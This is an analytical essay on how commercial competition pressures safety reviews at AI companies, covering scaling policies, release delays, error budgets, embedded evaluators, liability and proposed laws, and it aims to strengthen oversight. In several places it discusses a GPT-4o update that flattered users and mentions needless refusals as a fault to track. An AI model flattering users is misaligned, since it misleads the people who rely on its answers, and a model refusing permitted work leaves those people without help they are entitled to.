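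In February 2026, Anthropic dropped a promise from its Responsible Scaling Policy. GovAI's *Anthropic’s RSP v3.0* explains that earlier versions committed the company to pause development and deployment if it could not put adequate safeguards in place in time. An Anthropic executive said it made no sense to make such commitments alone "if competitors are blazing ahead", according to Semafor's *Anthropic eases AI safety restrictions to avoid slowing development*. Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.4* (2026) argues that if careful developers stopped while others continued, those with the weakest protections would set the pace. It adds that this situation has not yet arisen.

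Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.0* (2026) introduced an appendix of commitments that depend on competitors. In the appendix as it stood in July, Anthropic promises to delay its most capable models in two situations. If it has a clear lead, it will wait until it can make a strong argument that it has contained the catastrophic risk. If all its close competitors can already make such an argument, it will wait until its own precautions are at least as good as theirs. Neither promise covers the case where a rival is close behind and careless, which is when delay would do Anthropic the most commercial harm. Anthropic says it would strongly consider a pause in other circumstances, but it does not promise one.

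The first of these commitments resembles the behavior of the leading team in the model by Armstrong and colleagues, which can take more safety precautions when its lead is longer. Anthropic's reasoning is also close to Gan's result that one company's restraint achieves little by itself. But in both models, everyone ends up worse off if every company reasons this way.

Stelling and colleagues assessed 12 frameworks, several of which measure risk relative to competitors. They warn that standards could therefore fall together. Suppose three companies each let through one harmful request in 1,000, and each has promised only to stay safer than its weakest rival. If a newcomer lets through one in 100, the other three could relax to one in 110 without breaking their promises. OpenAI's condition about overall risk should prevent a fall of this size.

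These clauses concern catastrophic risks, and none allows a company to skip reviewing an ordinary update. They may still affect those reviews indirectly. If a company's policy is to consider competitors when handling the gravest risks, a manager with a late product update can more easily argue that it should also consider them in routine reviews.

### Evidence that companies accept delay

OpenAI has recently delayed products and training for safety reasons. Axios reports that, besides holding back GPT-6.1 Astra, the company paused two weeks of training on models intended for release in summer 2026 and kept its largest planned training run on hold. In November, OpenAI wrote in *Managing frontier AI risk* (2026) that its new requirements "slow the pace of model releases". A model now has to pass a safety review before it moves from research to use by staff, and another before it reaches customers.

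OpenAI has acknowledged that one of these delays, a pause in training in September, put it at a competitive disadvantage, according to People Matters' *OpenAI proposes limits on superintelligence to preserve human control*. It wants common standards so that careful developers don't lose business. The Free Press Journal's *'We Are Unapologetically On Team Humanity'* reports that Altman has said competitive pressure should not justify recklessness. Such statements are easy to make, but the pauses and the unreleased model are harder to dismiss as public relations.

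OpenAI made these decisions under the outside pressure that followed the Hugging Face break-in, which limits how much they prove. In the review model, an incident like this raises the loss a company expects from the next fault. If that loss rises from $40 million to $400 million, the best review length for the company becomes 9.2 days, the same as for society. Altman had also joined other industry leaders in calling for a slowdown, according to NPR's *OpenAI delays latest model over security concerns, as industry faces pressure* (2026). If rivals slow down too, a company loses less by delaying. The reviews may get shorter again if public attention fades or one large competitor speeds up.

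Companies also have a selfish reason to review updates, because bad ones can hurt them commercially. Customers pay by the month and can leave. Anthropic spent weeks investigating and repairing the Claude Code faults, but its account gives no figure for lost customers or revenue, so outsiders can't tell how large $L$ was.

This incentive works only for faults that customers notice and dislike. Programmers soon notice when their tool becomes forgetful. Users gave the flattering version of GPT-4o good ratings, so its flattery may have helped OpenAI's business in the short run. A person who never receives a warning about a medicine has no reason to cancel a subscription. Commercial self-interest therefore gives companies much more reason to keep reviews of speed and programming quality than reviews of honesty or caution.

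### Changes to live models

Most of this evidence is about new models. The testers who spoke to the Financial Times and Axios were assessing models before release, and the clauses about competitors mainly cover developing and deploying the most dangerous models. Altman has said that the older frameworks focused on releasing finished models and that attention now needs to move to training. That may be right for catastrophic risks, but it would move attention further from the prompts, filters and serving software that change after release.

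Much less is public about how commercial pressure affects reviews of those changes. The incidents in earlier sections show more clearly why companies made changes than how pressure affected the reviews. Two of the Claude Code faults came from attempts to make answers faster or cheaper. Anthropic had reviewed and tested both changes, though the reviews may have been too narrow.

OpenAI's approval of the flattering GPT-4o update resembles the reversed burden of proof at NASA, because testers with a vague worry had to argue against good test results. OpenAI has not said that a rival's launch or a deadline influenced its decision. The clearest case of a missing review is at xAI, where someone changed Grok's instructions without approval, and the company did not give a commercial reason for the change.

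Companies are also unlikely to publish the most damaging evidence. A company may explain in an incident report that a test was too narrow, but it has little reason to add that a manager cut the test short because a competitor had just launched. The change records described earlier could settle much of this, but only the companies have the dates needed to check. If the records showed that reviews were regularly shorter in the weeks around a rival's launch, or that more changes were classed as minor at the end of a quarter, that would be direct evidence of commercial pressure.

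## Ways to protect reviews from commercial pressure

Reviews tend to get shorter when the people who gain from an early release also decide how long the review lasts. A company can give that decision to someone else, or make it before anyone knows what the company would lose by delaying. Outsiders can also reduce what the company gains from releasing early. Most of these proposals come from studies of accidents in other industries or from the AI companies themselves, and there is little evidence about how well they work at AI developers.

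### A safety team outside the release chain

Before the *Challenger* launch, NASA's safety engineers reported to managers who were under pressure to launch. Barkett and colleagues conclude that an AI company's safety team should report separately from the managers under pressure to release a model, and that those managers shouldn't be able to overrule the team's decision to delay or stop a release. For example, the head of safety might answer to the board of directors and receive a bonus that doesn't depend on release dates. *Unsafe at any AUC* (Kroll, Smart and colleagues, 2026) also recommends senior posts for safety staff and rewards for people who habitually look for faults.

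Having a separate safety team run the tests mainly counters pressure over release dates, because a product manager can no longer shorten the tests to meet a deadline. If the safety team also sets each change's risk category, nobody on the product team can relabel a risky change as minor. But the chief executive and the board also feel pressure when a rival launches, and safety staff who own shares may lose money if a release is late. A separate team may also know too little about the product to see what a change could do. Kroll and colleagues warn that organisations can carry out safety activities for their own sake, without reducing any risk.

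The evidence comes mostly from investigations of disasters, so it can't show how often independent teams prevent accidents.

### Written objections and stopping rules

Barkett and colleagues also want companies to record every safety objection, answer it in writing and pass it to someone outside the release chain. Under this rule, whoever approved the flattering GPT-4o update would have had to explain in writing why good A/B test results outweighed the testers' unease. In doing so, they might have noticed that the test couldn't detect flattery.

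In all three disasters that Barkett and colleagues studied, people raised concerns through the proper channels, and managers followed procedure in overruling them. A written answer wouldn't necessarily have changed those decisions. Under a deadline, answers can also be as brief as "noted, low risk". A company could check twice a year which past objections turned out to be right, to learn how much weight to give its testers' unease.

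The stopping rules described earlier, which fix in advance what would block a release, also have to limit how often a team can repeat a test. Suppose a faulty version has a 20 percent chance of passing by luck. If the team can rerun a failed test twice, the chance that it passes at least once is

$$1 - 0.8^3 \approx 49\%$$

The review rule should set the number of test runs in advance and count all of them. Otherwise, each rerun after a failure can seem reasonable, since the first failure might have been noise.

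Barkett and colleagues add that a staged release should advance only on positive evidence of safety, and that the people who can halt it should be independent of those who ship it. But a stopping rule won't detect a fault that nobody tests for, such as when a 100-word limit made Claude Code worse at programming. Staff can look for missing tests by holding a pre-mortem before a release, in which they imagine that the release has failed and write down how that could have happened.

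### Error budgets

An error budget is a stopping rule for a whole service. Google's engineers popularised the method for keeping online services reliable. The company sets a target for how much of the time the service should work, and the rest is the amount of failure it will accept. With a target of 99.9 percent over 30 days, the budget is

$$(1 - 0.999) \times 30 \times 24 \times 60 = 43.2 \text{ minutes}$$

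The team can release changes as usual until it uses up the budget. After that, it can release only repairs and rollbacks until the period ends. A 20-minute outage would leave 23.2 minutes in the budget. A complete outage of 78 minutes, the length of Anthropic's partial outage in December 2025, would exceed the budget by 34.8 minutes.

Managers agree on the rule in advance, so nobody has to argue for a pause in the week of a launch. A product team that wants to release something important next week also has a reason to test today's small edit properly. But the method fails if managers grant exceptions for major launches, which are under the most pressure. It can also encourage a team with plenty of budget left at the end of the month to take risks.

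The flattering version of GPT-4o stayed online and kept answering, so it would not have used any of an ordinary error budget. To prevent such cases, a company would have to count bad answers against the budget, as well as downtime.

Suppose a company allows one seriously harmful answer in 10,000 health answers. A model grades a random sample of 600,000 answers a month, so the limit is 60 harmful answers. If the true rate is exactly one in 10,000, the monthly count will still vary by chance, usually between 45 and 75. The company would probably notice if the rate rose by half, but not if it rose by a tenth.

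The grader also makes mistakes. If it wrongly flags one good answer in 1,000, it produces about 600 false alarms. If it recognises only 77 percent of harmful answers, as the grader in Kaplan's medical tests did, it finds 46 of the 60. People then have to check about 650 flagged answers a month, which takes roughly 110 hours at ten minutes each. A large company can afford that, but its staff would be reading conversations about people's health. It could limit the check to conversations that users have agreed to share, though these may not be typical.

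Harmful behaviour can therefore be roughly counted if someone has described it in advance. But harms vary in severity far more than minutes of downtime do, so a missing warning about alcohol and encouragement to commit suicide shouldn't count against the same budget. I would use budgets for common, milder faults such as flattery, needless refusals and format errors. For the most serious harms, one confirmed case should be enough to halt releases.

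### Whether more approval means fewer failures

Several of these proposals add another person who must agree to a change. Surveys of ordinary software teams suggest that this can backfire. DORA's *State of DevOps 2019* (2019), from a research programme at Google, found that respondents were 2.6 times as likely to be low performers if significant changes needed approval from a senior manager or an outside body, such as a change advisory board. It found no evidence that these approvals were associated with fewer failed changes. Extra approvals may do harm by slowing teams down, so that they release larger batches of changes less often, and larger batches fail more. DORA's data supported this explanation.

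The explanation is plausible. If each change has a 2 percent chance of containing a fault, a batch of ten has an 18 percent chance of containing at least one. When something breaks, engineers have to consider all ten changes and their combinations. Releasing the changes separately makes faults easier to find and undo, though it doesn't remove them.

By 2019 the DORA programme had collected data from more than 31,000 professionals over six years (Forsgren, Humble and Frazelle, *2019 Accelerate State of DevOps Report*, 2019). But a survey like this shows which practices and results occur together, not whether one causes the other. A company with many outages may respond by creating an approval board, and a bank with old software may have both a board and slow releases. DORA also measures performance partly by speed, so a team that waits for approval will tend to look worse even if its changes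 are just as safe.

The finding about failures is more relevant here, but it rests on the absence of a correlation. Read literally, one sentence in the 2019 report says that earlier research linked heavier approval with lower failure rates. This is probably a wording mistake, since the 2018 book *Accelerate*, quoted in Team Topologies' *When DORA metrics meet governance in banking*, reports no correlation between outside approval and failure rates.

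In *Implementing technology change*, Britain's financial regulator, the FCA, analysed more than a million changes that financial firms made in 2019. Advisory boards approved over 90 percent of the major changes they reviewed, and in some firms the board rejected nothing all year. Major changes caused incidents 3.8 percent of the time, compared with 1.6 percent for all changes. Major changes are riskier to begin with, and teams may prepare more carefully when they expect a board to question them, so these figures don't prove that the boards were useless. Firms that made smaller, more frequent releases had fewer problems, and so did firms whose rules for managing change had been in place for over a year.

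Forrester's *The New Change Management* describes another survey, in which sending every change to a board did not correlate with availability or failure rates, but effective change management was strongly linked to availability. The evidence therefore counts against sending every change to a board, but not against review itself. DORA's *Streamlining change approval* recommends review by a colleague, automated tests and extra scrutiny for high-risk changes.

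The advice about small batches should apply well to AI models, because changes to a model can interact. The finding about failures applies less well, because DORA counts a change as failed if it degrades the service and needs a repair. A change that made a chatbot flatter its users would count only after somebody noticed. Review by outsiders could prevent such faults without affecting the survey's failure rate. An outside tester who runs the model also produces new evidence, while a board mostly reads what the team has written. For a prompt edit, a colleague's review and a broad set of automated tests are probably more useful than a committee. New weights can change behaviour in so many ways that an outside test is more likely to be worth the delay.

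### Evaluators with standing access

An embedded evaluator works inside the company all year with access similar to an employee's, while the outside testers described earlier need a new invitation for each model. In September, Amodei (2026) committed Anthropic to having such evaluators in *We Must Pace the Frontier* and compared them to the supervisors whom regulators place inside banks. An embedded evaluator can see when managers cut a test short or put a risky change in a lighter review category.

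GovAI's *Embedded Assessments for Frontier AI* recommends continuous assessment, detailed public reports at least every three months, and a clear way to escalate concerns. AI Evaluator Forum's *Minimum Conditions for Embedding Evaluators* (2026), signed by more than 100 people, calls for evaluators to control what they publish, have no other significant business with the company, and refuse any payment that depends on their findings. Apollo Research's *Principles for Embedded Evaluations* (2026) warns that embedded evaluations may achieve little if evaluators lack access or resources, or if companies give their findings little weight.

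In October Anthropic agreed to let METR, a non-profit, assess its models and safety practices. A month later METR published its finding that the models were improving nearly twice as fast with AI's help, according to The Straits Times' *Anthropic CEO Amodei outlines plan to put ‘speed limit’ on AI*. Embedded evaluators can therefore publish on sensitive subjects. But thezvi argues in *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay* that companies have not given evaluators the full access they promised, partly to protect trade secrets.

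Critics also doubt the evaluators' independence. *Dario Amodei's AI Cartel*, an opinion piece in The American Conservative, points out that METR gets some of its money from Open Philanthropy, whose co-founder now works at Anthropic and is married to its president. It also says that Anthropic is paying another evaluator, Accenture, $1 billion over five years. These ties don't show that any finding was biased, but a firm that hopes to renew a contract that large has a reason to avoid conflict with its client.

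Barkett and colleagues propose that evaluators be paid by sources other than the companies they assess. In June, Anthropic proposed a framework in which evaluators would be rated and assigned to companies, so that no company could choose the most lenient one, according to The Decoder's *Dario Amodei's new essay reads like a Cold War playbook*.

Evaluators also need enough time and authority. The Institute for Security and Technology (2026) criticises a proposed US framework in which CAISI, the government's AI testing centre, would evaluate models before release but could not block them. If CAISI missed its deadline, the developer could release the model anyway, so a staff shortage at CAISI could make the requirement meaningless.

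### Incident reports, whistleblowers and liability

American pilots can report their own mistakes to a system run by NASA instead of the aviation regulator. NASA removes the names, and the regulator generally doesn't punish an unintentional violation that the pilot reported promptly. Barkett and colleagues propose a similar anonymous, no-fault system for AI. They also want independent investigations with public findings, like those into American air accidents.

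An anonymous reporting system could collect near misses, such as when a manager cuts a five-day test to two days and nothing goes wrong. The reporting laws in California and New York cover only serious safety incidents. Anonymity would be harder to protect than in aviation, because there are only about five leading developers and a few technical details could identify one. The number of reports wouldn't show how often reviews are shortened, because it would also depend on how willing people are to report. Someone who deliberately bypassed a review shouldn't escape punishment by reporting it.

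Whistleblower laws protect employees who report what their managers want to hide, so they would help most when a company had knowingly skipped a review. But they usually cover only reports of lawbreaking or serious danger. California's SB 53, for instance, protects certain staff who report a catastrophic danger or a violation of that law. An employee who revealed that the company had skipped the health tests on a prompt edit might not qualify.

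In *A plan for how the new Congress saves us from AI disaster*, Wiblin sees signs that large majorities in both houses of Congress might support whistleblower protection and mandatory incident reporting. Overriding a presidential veto would take 67 votes in the Senate and 290 in the House.

Liability works by making a company pay for harm that others would otherwise bear. In the earlier model of review length, a company with a close rival did best with a review of 1.4 days. If possible damages raise its loss from a missed fault from $40 million to $200 million, and a day's delay still costs $500,000, the best length becomes

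$$t^* = \frac{\ln(0.5 \times 0.05 \times 200{,}000{,}000 \,/\, 500{,}000)}{0.5} \approx 4.6 \text{ days}$$

That is as long as the company's best review without the rival.

People harmed by a chatbot may not know that an update was responsible, let alone be able to prove it. Liability can also discourage written objections, because a lawyer could later use them in court. A standard of reasonable care reduces this problem, since a company that answered an objection seriously can use the written exchange in its defence.

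In a post reproduced in Townhall's *David Sacks Just Called Big AI’s Bluff* (2026), David Sacks, who co-chairs President Trump's council of science and technology advisers, argues that the threat of lawsuits and lost customers already gives the leading companies good reason to be careful. Amodei wants new safety rules in addition to liability, and companies that followed the rules would still be liable, according to InfoCom's *Ο επικεφαλής της Anthropic προτείνει όρια στην εκπαίδευση μοντέλων* (2026).

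### Rules for every company

A review rule that applies to every company reduces the competitive disadvantage of delay. If every company must spend five days on a review, none loses customers to a rival that skipped it.

In July 2026, 1,171 employees of leading AI companies signed *Pacing the Frontier* (2026). They wrote that every company and country faces intense pressure not to slow down alone, and asked the US government to support an international effort to develop ways of controlling the pace of automated AI research. Gold (2026) reported in *Employees at the world’s biggest AI companies are calling for a slowdown* that OpenAI and Anthropic welcomed the idea.

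The signatories did not ask for a pause, and they disagreed about what should follow. The Decoder's *Frontier AI developers urge international coordination to pace automated research* reports that one signatory from Google thought deliberate pacing could do more harm than good, but preferred a planned approach over panic in a crisis.

On 30 November Amodei (2026), in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, proposed five elements for a law:

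- risk assessments
- testing and auditing
- embedded evaluators
- a limit on how fast AI can improve its successors
- a link between gains in capability and progress on safety

Under the speed limit, a much more capable model would have to wait perhaps 60 to 90 days before it could help improve future models. The government could block the training, internal use or release of a model that posed an unacceptable risk. Anthropic's earlier draft bill was weaker because it would have required the government to ask a court to block a model. thezvi's *Anthropic Does Not Understand Why Its Draft Bill Was Unacceptable and Troubling* quotes the company's explanation.

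Anthropic itself will wait only 14 days. Amodei says even this wait stops a new model from immediately starting work on its successor, and that the company may lengthen it. The gap between 14 and 60 days is consistent with the argument that a company will accept more delay if its rivals must accept it too. Anthropic has also accepted some delay alone, postponing the initial training of its next model by at least six weeks.

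Sacks called the plan "regulatory capture", meaning that established companies would shape the rules to suit themselves. *Top AI builders are telling us plainly* (VandeHei and Allen, 2026) reports his argument that large laboratories can absorb the fixed costs, while companies with many small custom models can't. The point about costs is sound, since an evaluation programme that costs $20 million a year takes 0.1 percent of revenue at a company earning $20 billion, but 40 percent at one earning $50 million.

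VandeHei and Allen add that small models can be dangerous, especially if users can download them and remove their safeguards. Amodei's rules target frontier models, so the burden on small companies would depend on how the law defined "frontier". A revenue threshold like California's $500 million would exempt most small companies from the costliest duties.

Sacks argued in September that Anthropic and OpenAI lead the field and can slow down without a law. That is a fair objection to companies that blame their rivals for everything, but either one could lose customers to the other by slowing down. Amodei replies that nobody should rely on large technology companies to regulate themselves. He also accepts that some forms of coordination between companies are legally difficult without government support.

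Other critics consider the plan too weak. Common Dreams' *As Anthropic CEO Calls for AI Slowdown* quotes Representative Greg Casar, who wants to ban AI too powerful for humans to control. Business Standard's *Cyber experts question Anthropic CEO Amodei's proposals for AI regulation* raises the practical problem that the law would need measures of capability that are still in development. Congress had passed none of these proposals by 2 December.

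### Which proposals reach routine changes

The risk assessments Amodei proposes would apply when a company begins training a new frontier model or using one internally, according to ПРАЙМ's *Глава Anthropic предложил пять принципов законодательного регулирования ИИ* (2026). Adding a line to a system prompt, loosening a filter or switching to a cheaper way of storing the weights would not trigger an assessment.

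| Proposal | When it applies | Does it reach routine changes? |
|---|---|---|
| Independent safety team | When a change comes to the team | Yes, if the team also decides which changes are minor |
| Written objections | When someone objects | Yes |
| Stopping rules | When the company tests a change | Yes |
| Error budget | While the service is running | Yes |
| Embedded evaluators | All year, within agreed subjects | Only if these include product changes |
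| No-fault reports | After a mistake or near miss | Yes |
| Whistleblower protection | Mostly after lawbreaking or serious danger | Rarely |
| Liability | After harm that someone can prove | Yes, but only afterwards |
| Waiting periods and limits on capability | Before a new frontier model is used or developed further | No |

Embedded evaluators could easily check reviews of product changes too. GovAI wants them to examine at least how companies monitor their internal AI agents, what those agents may do, and whether the models are aligned, but it does not include product changes in this minimum. A company could add them by letting evaluators draw 30 change records at random each quarter and compare each review's planned and actual length. If managers had cut short one review in ten, the evaluators would have about a 96 percent chance of finding at least one case. They would also need the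 server logs, because a company that skips reviews may also leave changes out of its records.
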